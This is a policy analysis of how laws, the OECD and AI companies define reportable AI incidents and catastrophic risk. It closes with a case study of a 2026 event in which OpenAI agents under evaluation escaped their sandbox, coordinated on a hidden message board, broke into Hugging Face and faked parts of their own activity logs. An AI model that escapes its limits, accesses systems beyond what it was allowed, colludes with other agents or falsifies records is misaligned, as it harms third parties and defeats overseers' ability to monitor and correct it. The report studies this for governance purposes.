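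Companies face the same problem when they measure how much a model helps someone build a weapon. Each new model could look harmless compared with the last one, so some companies use a baseline from a fixed date. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* compares the help a model gives novices with what they could do using the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

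The federal exclusion applies only to the federal government. If the United States Army used Alder's model in a lawful operation that killed 200 people, the risk would fall outside the definition. The exclusion wouldn't apply to a foreign army or a state police force.

The exclusion for harm caused in combination with other software adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution. It makes clear, for example, that a developer is not responsible for a plane crash if separate navigation software failed and the developer's model only wrote the passenger announcements.

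The equity rule can determine whether an event meets the threshold. If an escaped agent destroys $600 million worth of a company's equipment and data, and the company's shares then lose $5 billion in value, only the $600 million counts, so the event is below the threshold. The rule makes sense because share prices fall for many reasons, and panic among investors could otherwise make a modest breach count as a catastrophe under the law.

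### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to meet its new legal duties, and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

The newer document has a much lower threshold. It covers risks of severe harm, including "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages or losses" from a single incident. If "thousands" in OpenAI's own policy means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, that policy requires 40 times as many casualties and 200 times as much damage. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

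OpenAI's 2026 definition differs slightly from SB 53's because it mentions fatalities but not serious injuries. Sixty serious injuries would therefore exceed California's threshold but not the figure in OpenAI's framework. This probably has little legal effect, because OpenAI also writes that the framework manages catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them. OpenAI's definition is broader in other ways. The word "including" leaves room for harms that have no numerical threshold, and the framework has a category for harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which SB 53 doesn't cover.

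OpenAI also uses this framework as its public summary for the EU's Code of Practice. Its European document therefore contains California's casualty threshold, although the EU's duty to report starts at one death.

OpenAI's framework mostly promises a procedure for handling incidents. The company has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which covers more than legally reportable events, and a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. Staff assess a possible incident, investigate its cause and impact, and check whether a law requires a report or a voluntary commitment makes some other disclosure advisable. OpenAI promises to file legally required reports by the deadline, but makes no firm promise to report anything else. The framework doesn't include the response plan's definitions, so outsiders can't tell which events OpenAI treats as safety incidents.

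### Anthropic's definition without numbers

Anthropic deliberately sets no general casualty figure. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its policy for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and expressly declines to adopt a statutory definition. For new chemical and biological weapons, its benchmark is events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Governments have reported about seven million deaths from COVID-19, more than 100,000 times California's threshold.

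One of Anthropic's thresholds involves no victims. It applies if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal period, which gives 3 × 3 = 9-fold growth overall. At twice the pace, two periods' growth would happen in one, giving 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth.

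Anthropic replaced its policy with a third major version in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by 8 July. It now promises a public Risk Report every three to six months. If it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must also publish an analysis within 30 days. If staff report a breach of the policy, and Anthropic confirms both the breach and a material safety risk, it must notify its board but can choose whether to tell the public. These commitments don't include reporting incidents to a government.

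Anthropic deals with its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it announced in December 2025. The company said the framework covers how it responds to safety incidents. It describes this as its framework for SB 53 and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

Both companies have therefore put their legal commitments in a frontier AI framework and their broader, voluntary safety policy in a separate document. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but a breach of the voluntary policy probably wouldn't lead to a fine by itself. However, SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, including statements in a voluntary policy.

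### Other developers and the Seoul commitments

Other large developers' 2025 frameworks relied mainly on capabilities and scenarios. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set capability levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework tracked capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. Meta's Frontier AI Framework listed catastrophic outcomes, including widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. xAI's Risk Management Framework had numerical limits, but they applied to test results, such as how often a model answered questions it should refuse.

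Google DeepMind and xAI made cautious promises about telling the authorities. Google DeepMind aimed to share information with governments if a model reached one of the company's capability levels and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. xAI wrote that it might notify law enforcement if it learned of an imminent and significantly harmful event. These versions of their policies date from before SB 53 took effect, and later ones may define harm differently.

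The Seoul commitments of May 2024 use the term "severe risks" without defining it. Each signatory could set its own threshold for when such a risk, if not reduced, would be intolerable. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* cites the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks as examples of what the commitments call for. OpenAI's figure of thousands of people and Anthropic's reference to existential threats are therefore both acceptable readings of "severe". The signatories didn't promise to report individual incidents to an authority.

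### Four events compared

The following events illustrate the differences. Each involves an Alder model above both the American and the EU compute thresholds.

- **Medical advice:** A chatbot wrongly tells a user that two medicines are safe together. The user takes both and dies.
- **Gas attack:** A man uses a model's expert-level help to make and release a toxic gas. It seriously injures 60 people, and nobody dies.
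- **Fraud:** A gang starts an agent and leaves it to run without supervision. The agent defrauds 60,000 people of $50,000 each, or $3 billion in total.
- **Discrimination:** A recruitment system rejects thousands of applicants because of their ethnicity. Nobody suffers a physical injury.

The table shows whether the harm in each event is of the size and kind that each text describes, assuming the event meets the text's other conditions.

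| Text and term | Medical advice | Gas attack | Fraud | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: serious incident | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| California, New York and Illinois: catastrophic risk | No | Yes | Only if it is a single incident | No |
| New York bill, June 2025: critical harm | No | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, 2025: severe harm | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, 2026: systemic risk | No | Below the figure, but possibly covered | Only if it is a single incident | No |
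| Anthropic, 2026: catastrophic risk | No | No | No | No |
| Seoul commitments: severe risk | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not |

The texts differ most on the fraud. The American state laws list theft by false pretence as relevant conduct, and the loss is three times the threshold, but it is unclear whether 60,000 frauds count as one incident. Alder could argue that each victim suffered a separate fraud on a different day. An attorney general could answer that one agent carried out one plan after one instruction. Alder probably has the better argument, because the July 2025 draft of SB 53 covered harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" and legislators removed those words.

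New York's June 2025 bill would have covered the fraud more easily because it referred to "rights in money" and had no single-incident condition, even though its casualty threshold was about twice as high. Alder could still have argued in its defence that it couldn't reasonably have prevented what the gang did.

The EU's answer on fraud is less certain than its other three. The Commission's draft guidance explains harm to property mainly through damaged objects, such as a lorry that no longer works, so it gives little guidance on stolen savings. But it also mentions the effect on people's livelihoods, and a loss of $50,000 could ruin many households.

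Discrimination counts only under the EU AI Act. Goodwin describes SB 53 as focused on catastrophic risk rather than bias, misinformation or privacy. Anthropic likewise leaves harms that don't meet its definition of catastrophe to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

### Risks to plan for and harms to report

The company thresholds are high partly because planning for a risk takes a lot of work. A developer has to imagine how a disaster could happen, test whether its model could contribute, and build safeguards in advance. It can't do this for every way a general-purpose model might hurt one person, so a high threshold keeps the planning manageable. Reporting an incident takes much less work because the event has already happened and nobody has to estimate how likely it was.

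Suppose one model has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a disaster that kills 10,000 people. Its expected toll is

0.01 × 10,000 = 100 deaths a year

If a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, the chance that nothing happens for ten years is 0.99^10, or about 90%. A reporting system will probably have no deaths to record before the disaster, so somebody has to assess the risk beforehand. A chatbot that kills one person a week causes 52 deaths a year, about half the first model's expected annual number. A reporting system with a low threshold would detect the chatbot quickly, but one with a threshold designed for the first model would miss it completely.

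Developers test whether a model could cause harm, because they need to act before the harm occurs. OpenAI's framework has three tiers for most risk categories. A model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help with making a known threat, whether or not any novice has tried. OpenAI has also treated models as having reached a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. A model can reach a high-risk tier without having hurt anyone, and doing so isn't an incident under the state laws or the EU's definition.

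The EU's AI Act uses separate definitions for planning and reporting. Providers must assess and reduce "systemic risk", which the Act defines without a casualty figure, and must report "serious incidents". The state laws use the definition of catastrophic risk for both tasks. It determines what a large developer's framework must cover and sets the threshold for reporting most harm from a model that is still under its user's control.

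The legislators made an exception for loss of control, where one injury is enough. They could have set a similarly low threshold for harm from expert-level help with weapons and kept the figure of 50 for planning. As the laws stand, if the gas attack had seriously injured 40 people instead of 60, Alder would have had no duty to report it in any of the three states.

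## How do the OECD, standards bodies and other countries define an incident?

The OECD ranks events by how much harm they did or could have done, from a hazard that hurt nobody to a disaster. American and European laws instead divide events into those a company must report and those it need not. The OECD's definitions are not legally binding, but other bodies have borrowed them widely.

### The OECD's ladder

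Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out the definitions after the OECD had reviewed more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. An AI incident is "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- (a) injury to people or harm to their health, including their mental health
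- (b) disruption of the way critical infrastructure is managed and run
- (c) violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- (d) harm to property, communities or the environment.

The other terms build on this list. The examples in the table are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Something that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident" | An agent gets into a hospital's appointment system, and staff lock it out before it changes anything |
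| Serious hazard | Something that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster | An agent reaches the controls of the drug pumps, and staff lock it out in time |
| Incident | One of the four harms occurs | The agent slows a pump, and a patient feels ill for an hour |
| Serious incident | Someone dies, or one of the harms is serious; a disruption of infrastructure must also be irreversible | The patient dies |
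| Disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope" | Pumps fail across a whole region, which needs outside help to treat its patients |

The OECD's definition of a serious incident follows a draft of the EU's, but it is broader in some ways. It covers harm to communities, and it allows a series of small incidents to count as a serious one. For example, if a chatbot's advice made 10,000 people slightly ill over a year, the whole series could count as one serious incident. The American state laws, by contrast, require catastrophic harm to come from a single incident.

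An ordinary incident can be very minor. Financial loss counts as harm to property, so a chatbot that wrongly charges a customer €50 has caused an incident. The definition also covers many frauds that are hard to classify under the EU's AI Act. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a woman who lost €830,000 to scammers who used deepfakes to pose as Brad Pitt.

The hazard category is harder to use because it includes both near misses and dangers that have not yet led to an event. A weak password on a hospital agent can count as a hazard, as can an agent that came within seconds of stopping the pumps. The definition sets no probability threshold for "plausibly", so two authorities could reasonably disagree about the password. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats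 the type of incident and the extent to which a risk has materialised as separate design choices. An authority could therefore ask for reports of near misses without asking for reports of every weakness discovered.

### The 2025 reporting framework

To be comparable, incident reports must use the same definition and contain the same information. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 possible questions from four sources, including a portal for product recalls, and kept 29. Ten of these appear in at least three of the sources, and the authors added the other 19 to fill gaps.

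Only seven of the 29 fields are mandatory:

1. a title
2. a description of the incident
3. how the AI system is related to it, such as direct cause, contributing factor or failure to act
4. who is submitting the report
5. supporting material
6. severity, on the OECD's ladder
7. the type of harm.

The optional fields include the date, the country, the name and version of the system, and the company that developed or deployed it. Others cover the number of people affected, how autonomously the system acted, whether several AI systems interacted, and how to reproduce the incident.

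A report can therefore be complete without saying when the event happened or whose model was involved. Making these details optional is reasonable for a form that anyone can fill in, since a fraud victim may not know which model the scammers used, but it is harder to justify when a developer reports on its own model. Without these details, an authority may not notice that two reports describe the same event. Perset and colleagues expect some authorities to make more fields mandatory.

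The form also fits poorly with the American state laws. All three states require reports to cover internal use, but the form has no field for it, and the earliest stage listed in its deployment question is a pilot project. California requires the date but not a severity level, so someone would have to read each Californian report and choose a level before adding it to an OECD data set.

### Two databases with different rules

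*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The database's human editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They file a concern separately, as an "issue", if it doesn't yet involve a specific event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) traces that category to a backlog of submissions that didn't meet the criteria for an incident.

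The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated process. The monitor draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. An AI system built for the monitor then sorts the events by country, severity and type of harm.

These rules can give different results for the same event:

| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD's monitor |
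|---|---|---|
| A cloned voice persuades someone to send money, and a bank employee stops the transfer | Incident, as near harm | Hazard, if the news covers it |
| A factory robot detects its own fault and shuts down safely, and a newspaper reports it | Usually not an incident | Possibly a hazard |
| A company infringes copyright by training a model on books, and the news covers it | Probably not an incident | Incident |
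| A court filing describes an injury caused by an AI system, and no news outlet covers it | Incident | Not found |

The copyright case differs because the OECD counts harm from developing a system, while Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to record an event merely because someone collected data to train AI. The court filing differs because of the sources. This difference may shrink, because the OECD said in 2025 that it planned to accept submissions from the public as well as news reports.

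Atherton and McGregor count an event as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. It is a near harm if a worker who happens to be nearby cuts a dangerous robot's power, but usually not if the robot's own safeguard stops it.

This distinction is hard to apply to AI agents. Suppose an Alder engineer who monitors the company's agents stops one as it enters a hospital's network. The guide's definition of an AI system can include human operators and workflows, so the engineer might count as part of the system and the intervention as a safeguard that worked. But the engineer also resembles the worker who cut the power. It is probably better to record the event as a near harm, because the agent had already got past the controls meant to keep it out of the hospital.

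The number of records also depends on how editors group events. Several articles about one event share a record, but editors may keep a record for a whole fraud campaign alongside separate records for individual victims. A campaign with three well-documented victims could therefore appear as one incident or as four.

### Do technical standards define an incident?

Technical standards define safety but do little to settle which failures a company should report. NIST, the American government's standards institute, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Schwab and colleagues note that the framework takes its definition of "safe" from an international specification, ISO/IEC TS 5723. Under that definition, a system is safe if using it in specified conditions doesn't endanger people, property or the environment. A system can fail this test without hurting anyone, and failing it creates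 no duty to report. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI does describe AI incidents, in wording close to the OECD's.

The international bodies ISO and IEC have published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, guidance on AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 includes a control on telling users about incidents but does not define an AI incident. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) finds that in most jurisdictions AI incident reporting has no standard taxonomy, systematic procedure or certification.

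Some laws refer to standards, but not to define incidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards, but it contains its own list of critical safety incidents. The EU's AI Act gives legal weight to harmonised standards, which are European standards whose references the EU has published in its Official Journal. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are working on standards for high-risk systems. Schwab and colleagues found no harmonised standard for general-purpose models. Even a finished one could only help a company detect and escalate serious incidents, because the Act itself defines them.

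### Reporting rules in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues also looked for incident-reporting duties in their twenty jurisdictions, none of which hosts a frontier developer. Five researchers searched official texts between 8 June and 30 July 2026, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. The search found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. A provision counted as incident reporting if it required or recommended notifying someone and was triggered by at least one of the harms in the OECD's definition of a serious incident.

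The data set has 105 records on serious incident reporting: 27 operative provisions and 78 confirmed absences, which the researchers recorded only after a completed search found nothing. The sample has only twenty jurisdictions, so the absences can't be a count of countries. They seem to be recorded mostly text by text. Eight jurisdictions have no reporting duty: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany have only the duties that come from EU law.

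Most of the 27 operative provisions would be hard to enforce:

- 19 state no consequence for failing to report.
- Only six set a deadline in hours or days.
- Nine apply to the provider of a model or system, and only three of those are binding and in force, all of them in EU law.
- Three have both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in EU law, and the third is a Brazilian rule for courts.

India's AI guidelines deliberately separate a national incident database from penalties so that companies have less reason to hide failures.

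Schwab and colleagues report that no text in their sample imposes a binding duty to report a near miss. They acknowledge, however, that their method wouldn't detect a duty that covered only near misses, because the OECD's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. The finding is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. The method may also favour the EU, whose draft law helped to shape the OECD's definition. The sample leaves out the United States, China and Vietnam. Vietnam's AI law, which took effect in March 2026, has its own duty to report serious incidents.

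In a separate assessment of 24 countries, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly found relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses in fewer than 30% of them, or at most seven.

### China, South Korea, Brazil and Japan

China has no single legal definition of an AI incident. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers that offer services to the public to act when they discover illegal content, including by correcting the model and reporting to the authorities. Providers must therefore report illegal output whether or not it hurts anyone. The measures don't cover a model that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China.

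An escaped agent is more likely to fall under China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025. They define an incident as an event that harms networks, information systems or their data and negatively affects the state, society or the economy. Possible causes include attacks, human actions and software defects, so the rules can apply whether or not AI was involved. Incidents must be reported if they reach the second-lowest of four levels. An event reaches that level if, for example, it exposes the personal data of a million people or causes direct losses of 5 million yuan (about $700,000), which is less than a thousandth of the American states' $1 billion threshold. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh use a definition of "AI incident" much like the OECD's, but their report is not an official Chinese text.

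South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers above its compute threshold to have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, but it doesn't define these incidents. According to Schwab and colleagues, neither the act nor its decree creates a channel for reporting them. The country's reporting provision is in voluntary guidelines for the financial sector, which ask companies to report immediately when an AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk "has occurred or may occur". The guidelines therefore cover some events before any harm occurs.

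Brazil's main AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, would require reports of "serious security incidents". These include risks to life and physical integrity, interruptions of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and serious violations of fundamental rights. Because a risk to life is enough, the bill would cover some near misses that the EU's definition leaves out. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of July 2026. The Brazilian rule already in force covers only the judiciary, which must report adverse events involving generative AI within 72 hours.

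A 2026 Japanese guideline on government use of generative AI requires public bodies to report AI incidents to another part of the government, and places a related duty on suppliers. It doesn't bind developers in general. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", so the guideline may have more effect than its legal status implies.

| Country | Text | Reportable event | Deadline | Status |
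|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Generative AI measures | Illegal content | No fixed period | Binding |
| China | Cybersecurity incident measures | Harm to networks or data above set levels | 1 to 4 hours, depending on who reports | Binding |
| South Korea | Financial-sector guidelines | AI incident with potential systemic effects, actual or expected | Immediately | Voluntary |
| Brazil | AI bill | Serious security incident, including a risk to life | For an authority to set | Not enacted |
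| Brazil | Rule for the judiciary | Adverse event involving generative AI | 72 hours | Binding on courts |
| Japan | Government procurement guideline | AI incident in government use | No fixed period | Guidance for public bodies and suppliers |

### Putting incidents on a common scale

Researchers have proposed some schemes that sort incidents by cause, such as a flaw in the training data, and others that sort them by harm, such as financial loss. Sidhu and colleagues argue that using several schemes at once can help because they answer different questions, whereas conflicting legal definitions create conflicting duties. But the AI Incident Database hosts several schemes and has applied none of them to all its records. Categories based on technology also go out of date. A scheme designed before today's language models would put most recent incidents under "other".

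None of these schemes shows whether AI is becoming more dangerous. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to figures that Schwab and colleagues cite. That is a 55% rise, but if people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, recorded incidents per use fell.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore propose classifying a kind of harm by two trends: how much people are exposed to it, and how much harm occurs per unit of exposure. The analyst first fixes who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. The trends then give one of four results:

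| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 1,000 of 10 million conversations one year, and in 1,500 of 20 million the next:

1,000 ÷ 10 million = 100 per million

1,500 ÷ 20 million = 75 per million

The number of dangerous conversations has risen by half, but the result is labelled "mitigating" because each conversation has become safer. The label is useful for judging whether the developer's safeguards work, but it could mislead a health authority, which has 500 more cases to deal with.

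The result also depends on figures that are often poor. If the second year's 20 million conversations could be anywhere from 10 to 40 million, the rate lies between 37.5 and 150 per million, and nobody can tell whether it rose or fell. Mengesha and colleagues draw many random values from the plausible ranges and report how often each result comes up. They treat changes of less than about 5% as flat, and cases where the direction is unclear as unclassifiable. They recommend giving no estimate if experts can't narrow it to within a factor of 100.

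Their test case, on chatbots and self-harm, shows how much the underlying records vary. Of the twelve matching entries for 2025, six concerned individual people, three described safety tests and three combined many cases. An analyst would have to remove the tests to count injured people, but would keep them to count dangerous replies.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* takes a simpler approach, dividing coverage into 14 themes and tracking each theme's share of the total. This prevents growth in overall coverage from distorting the comparison, but a theme's share can fall even as its cases increase if journalists become more interested in something else.

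Better estimates would need figures on how much people use each model. Developers have these figures but rarely publish them in detail, and the American reporting forms have no field for them. The OECD's form has an optional question on how widely a system is deployed, but the answer options range from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries, so a widely used chatbot could double its traffic without changing category.

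## Was OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face a reportable incident?

California's emergency services office has said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but no EU authority appears to have ruled on whether the AI Act required the notification.

### What happened

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack by running them as agents in an environment it had tried to cut off from the internet. To measure their full ability, it had turned off safeguards that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks.

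OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that agents began looking for answers elsewhere when they got stuck. Without being told to, they left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, which they guessed might hold the solutions. The agents should have worked separately, but they had created a message board where they shared discoveries and divided up the work. About 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

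Hugging Face detected and disclosed the intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no sign that anyone had tampered with the models it hosts for the public, and informed law enforcement.

These dates matter for the legal analysis:

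| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, then makes repairs and resumes testing |
| 10–13 July | Agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
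| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI takes responsibility publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their findings |

The outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, could examine only part of this. Mission Local reports that their access covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and that they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. The evidence of what OpenAI knew in May therefore comes largely from OpenAI itself.

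### Three of the four state categories

Only California's law was in force in July 2026. OpenAI's account doesn't give the internal model's training compute, but it describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model also involved in the breach. Both models' training compute is therefore probably above the threshold of 10^26 operations. California's reporting duty also covers unreleased models, so the main question is whether the breach was one of the four kinds of event listed in the law.

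Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, conclude that three of the four categories don't apply because the breach did too little harm:

| Category | What fits | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Agents carried out a cyberattack without human direction | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
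| Loss of control | Agents left their test environment and ignored its limits | Death or injury |

The agents' conduct was close to what most people would call a loss of control, and OpenAI has since warned that today's models could cause "loss-of-control incidents". But Hugging Face lost time, money and data, and none of these losses count under the category in the third row.

### Was it deception of the developer?

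The fourth category requires no harm, but it has several other conditions. Arnold and Llerena thought the breach may have met some of them, but found it far less clear that it met them all.

They wrote in July, when it wasn't clear from public accounts whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The agents had tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but an agent that openly uses every available means to solve its task isn't obviously deceiving anyone. In August, Mission Local reported METR's finding that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception much easier to establish.

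The deception must also serve to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring, as false logs could. Most of the escape fits this requirement less well, because the agents got out by exploiting software flaws, which defeats a control but doesn't necessarily deceive anyone. They also forged administrator credentials on OpenAI's systems, but it's debatable whether giving a program a false credential deceives the company that runs it. Tricking Hugging Face's systems wouldn't count, since Hugging Face wasn't the developer.

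Some evidence suggests that concealment was not the main problem. Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank CEP, that some agents appear to have recognised in their written reasoning that their actions were illegitimate. OpenAI has a system that monitors such reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests, so the agents could not have deceived it, although they could still have deceived anyone who relied on the logs. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

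#### The exception for evaluations

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly. The test was designed to elicit hacking on set tasks in a controlled environment but, as far as they knew, not deception or an attack on a real company.

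The narrower reading seems better, because the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception. On KQED's reading, a developer could exclude almost anything a model does during a test. The exception also barely applies to what happened in May, because the agents first built their message board during training runs.

#### Increased catastrophic risk

Whether the breach fits this category probably depends on whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy. The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far less than a disaster that kills dozens of people. They add that most capability improvements increase the possible consequences of a model's actions, so greater capability alone can't be enough to satisfy the condition.

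There is also a reasonable argument that the breach was reportable. The law's definition of catastrophic risk lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both at once, against a real company and using previously unknown flaws. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and later held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

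OpenAI could answer that it had removed the usual safeguards. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software that its customers use, attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. That is good evidence about the risk from the released product. But the law also covers internal use, and the result is weaker evidence about internal testing, where OpenAI hadn't applied those protections.

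The wording also requires the manner of the deception to demonstrate the increased risk, so it may not be enough that the attack as a whole was alarming. If the false logs were a minor part of the attack, OpenAI could argue that they demonstrated little added risk.

#### When a report would have been due

If the breach was reportable, California law required OpenAI to report it within 15 days of discovering it. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, the deadline was 4 August. Under New York's 72-hour rule, it would have been 23 July.

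California's reporting period could also have started in late May, which would put the deadline in mid-June, almost a month before the agents reached Hugging Face. That start date applies only if the team had already found a critical safety incident. Unauthorised messages between agents aren't necessarily deceptive, and OpenAI says the leaders who responded to the July outage didn't know of the message board or understand its significance.

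### What California's authorities have said

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

This is the clearest official answer so far, but it has limits. Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its findings, so Snow may not have considered the false logs. In the reported remark, Snow also didn't identify which condition the breach failed to meet. The office only receives reports, while the attorney general enforces the law and can take a different view in court.

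Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the breach. It could look beyond the reporting duty, because SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own frontier AI frameworks. OpenAI has acknowledged that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident, but no authority has said that these weaknesses violated its framework.

Earlier drafts of the state laws would probably have covered the breach. The July 2025 version of SB 53 covered a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", and Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines and replace credentials. New York's June 2025 bill covered critical failures of technical controls that gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047, an earlier bill the governor vetoed, would also have covered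 the breach.

A report under the final law would have given California little information that OpenAI didn't publish anyway. Arnold and Llerena listed what outsiders still needed to know as of July, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, and how long OpenAI took to notice. The state's form includes no direct questions about these details, several of which OpenAI provided in its August account.

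### Applying the EU definition

Under the AI Act, whether OpenAI had to report the breach depends partly on which model did what. Digital SME Alliance, a European association of small technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had to report serious incidents involving it. But the internal research model was responsible for most of the intrusion.

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the research model "pre-release". A week later, it clarified that it had never intended to release the model. This weakens the case for applying the Act, unless the model came from the same pre-training run as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's August summary compares the two models' scale but doesn't say whether they came from the same run.

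Küsters concludes that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules, citing the exemption for pre-market testing and the link between Article 55 and market placement. This argument is persuasive for the research model but much less so for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a version without the usual safeguards, but the Commission would probably treat that version and the released one as the same model.

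But GPT-5.6 Sol played a fairly small part in the breach. Its agents reproduced one of the attack methods and copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If the Act covers only GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the damage came from a model it doesn't cover.

#### Was the incident serious?

Even if the Act covers both models, the breach has to have led to one of the four outcomes in Article 3(49):

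- **Death or serious harm to health:** nobody was hurt.
- **Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure:** Hugging Face probably isn't critical infrastructure in the legal sense, and it was able to rebuild the affected machines.
- **Breach of duties that protect fundamental rights:** a large leak of personal data might qualify. On 16 July, Hugging Face was still assessing whether customer or partner data was affected. OpenAI later described the stolen material as limited private data.
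- **Serious harm to property:** the Commission's draft guidance deals mainly with damaged objects, and it's unclear how it would apply to copied data and the cost of repairs.

None of these fits the breach well. The OECD's definition is easier to meet because it doesn't require serious harm, and the OECD's automated monitor recorded the event. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) treats the damage to Hugging Face's infrastructure as a form of disruption. An AI system wrote that explanation, and the OECD warns that such entries don't represent its official views.

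The case that the breach was reportable is stronger under the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, if a voluntary code can widen the Act's definition. The Code gives companies five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, so OpenAI's deadline would have been 25 July.

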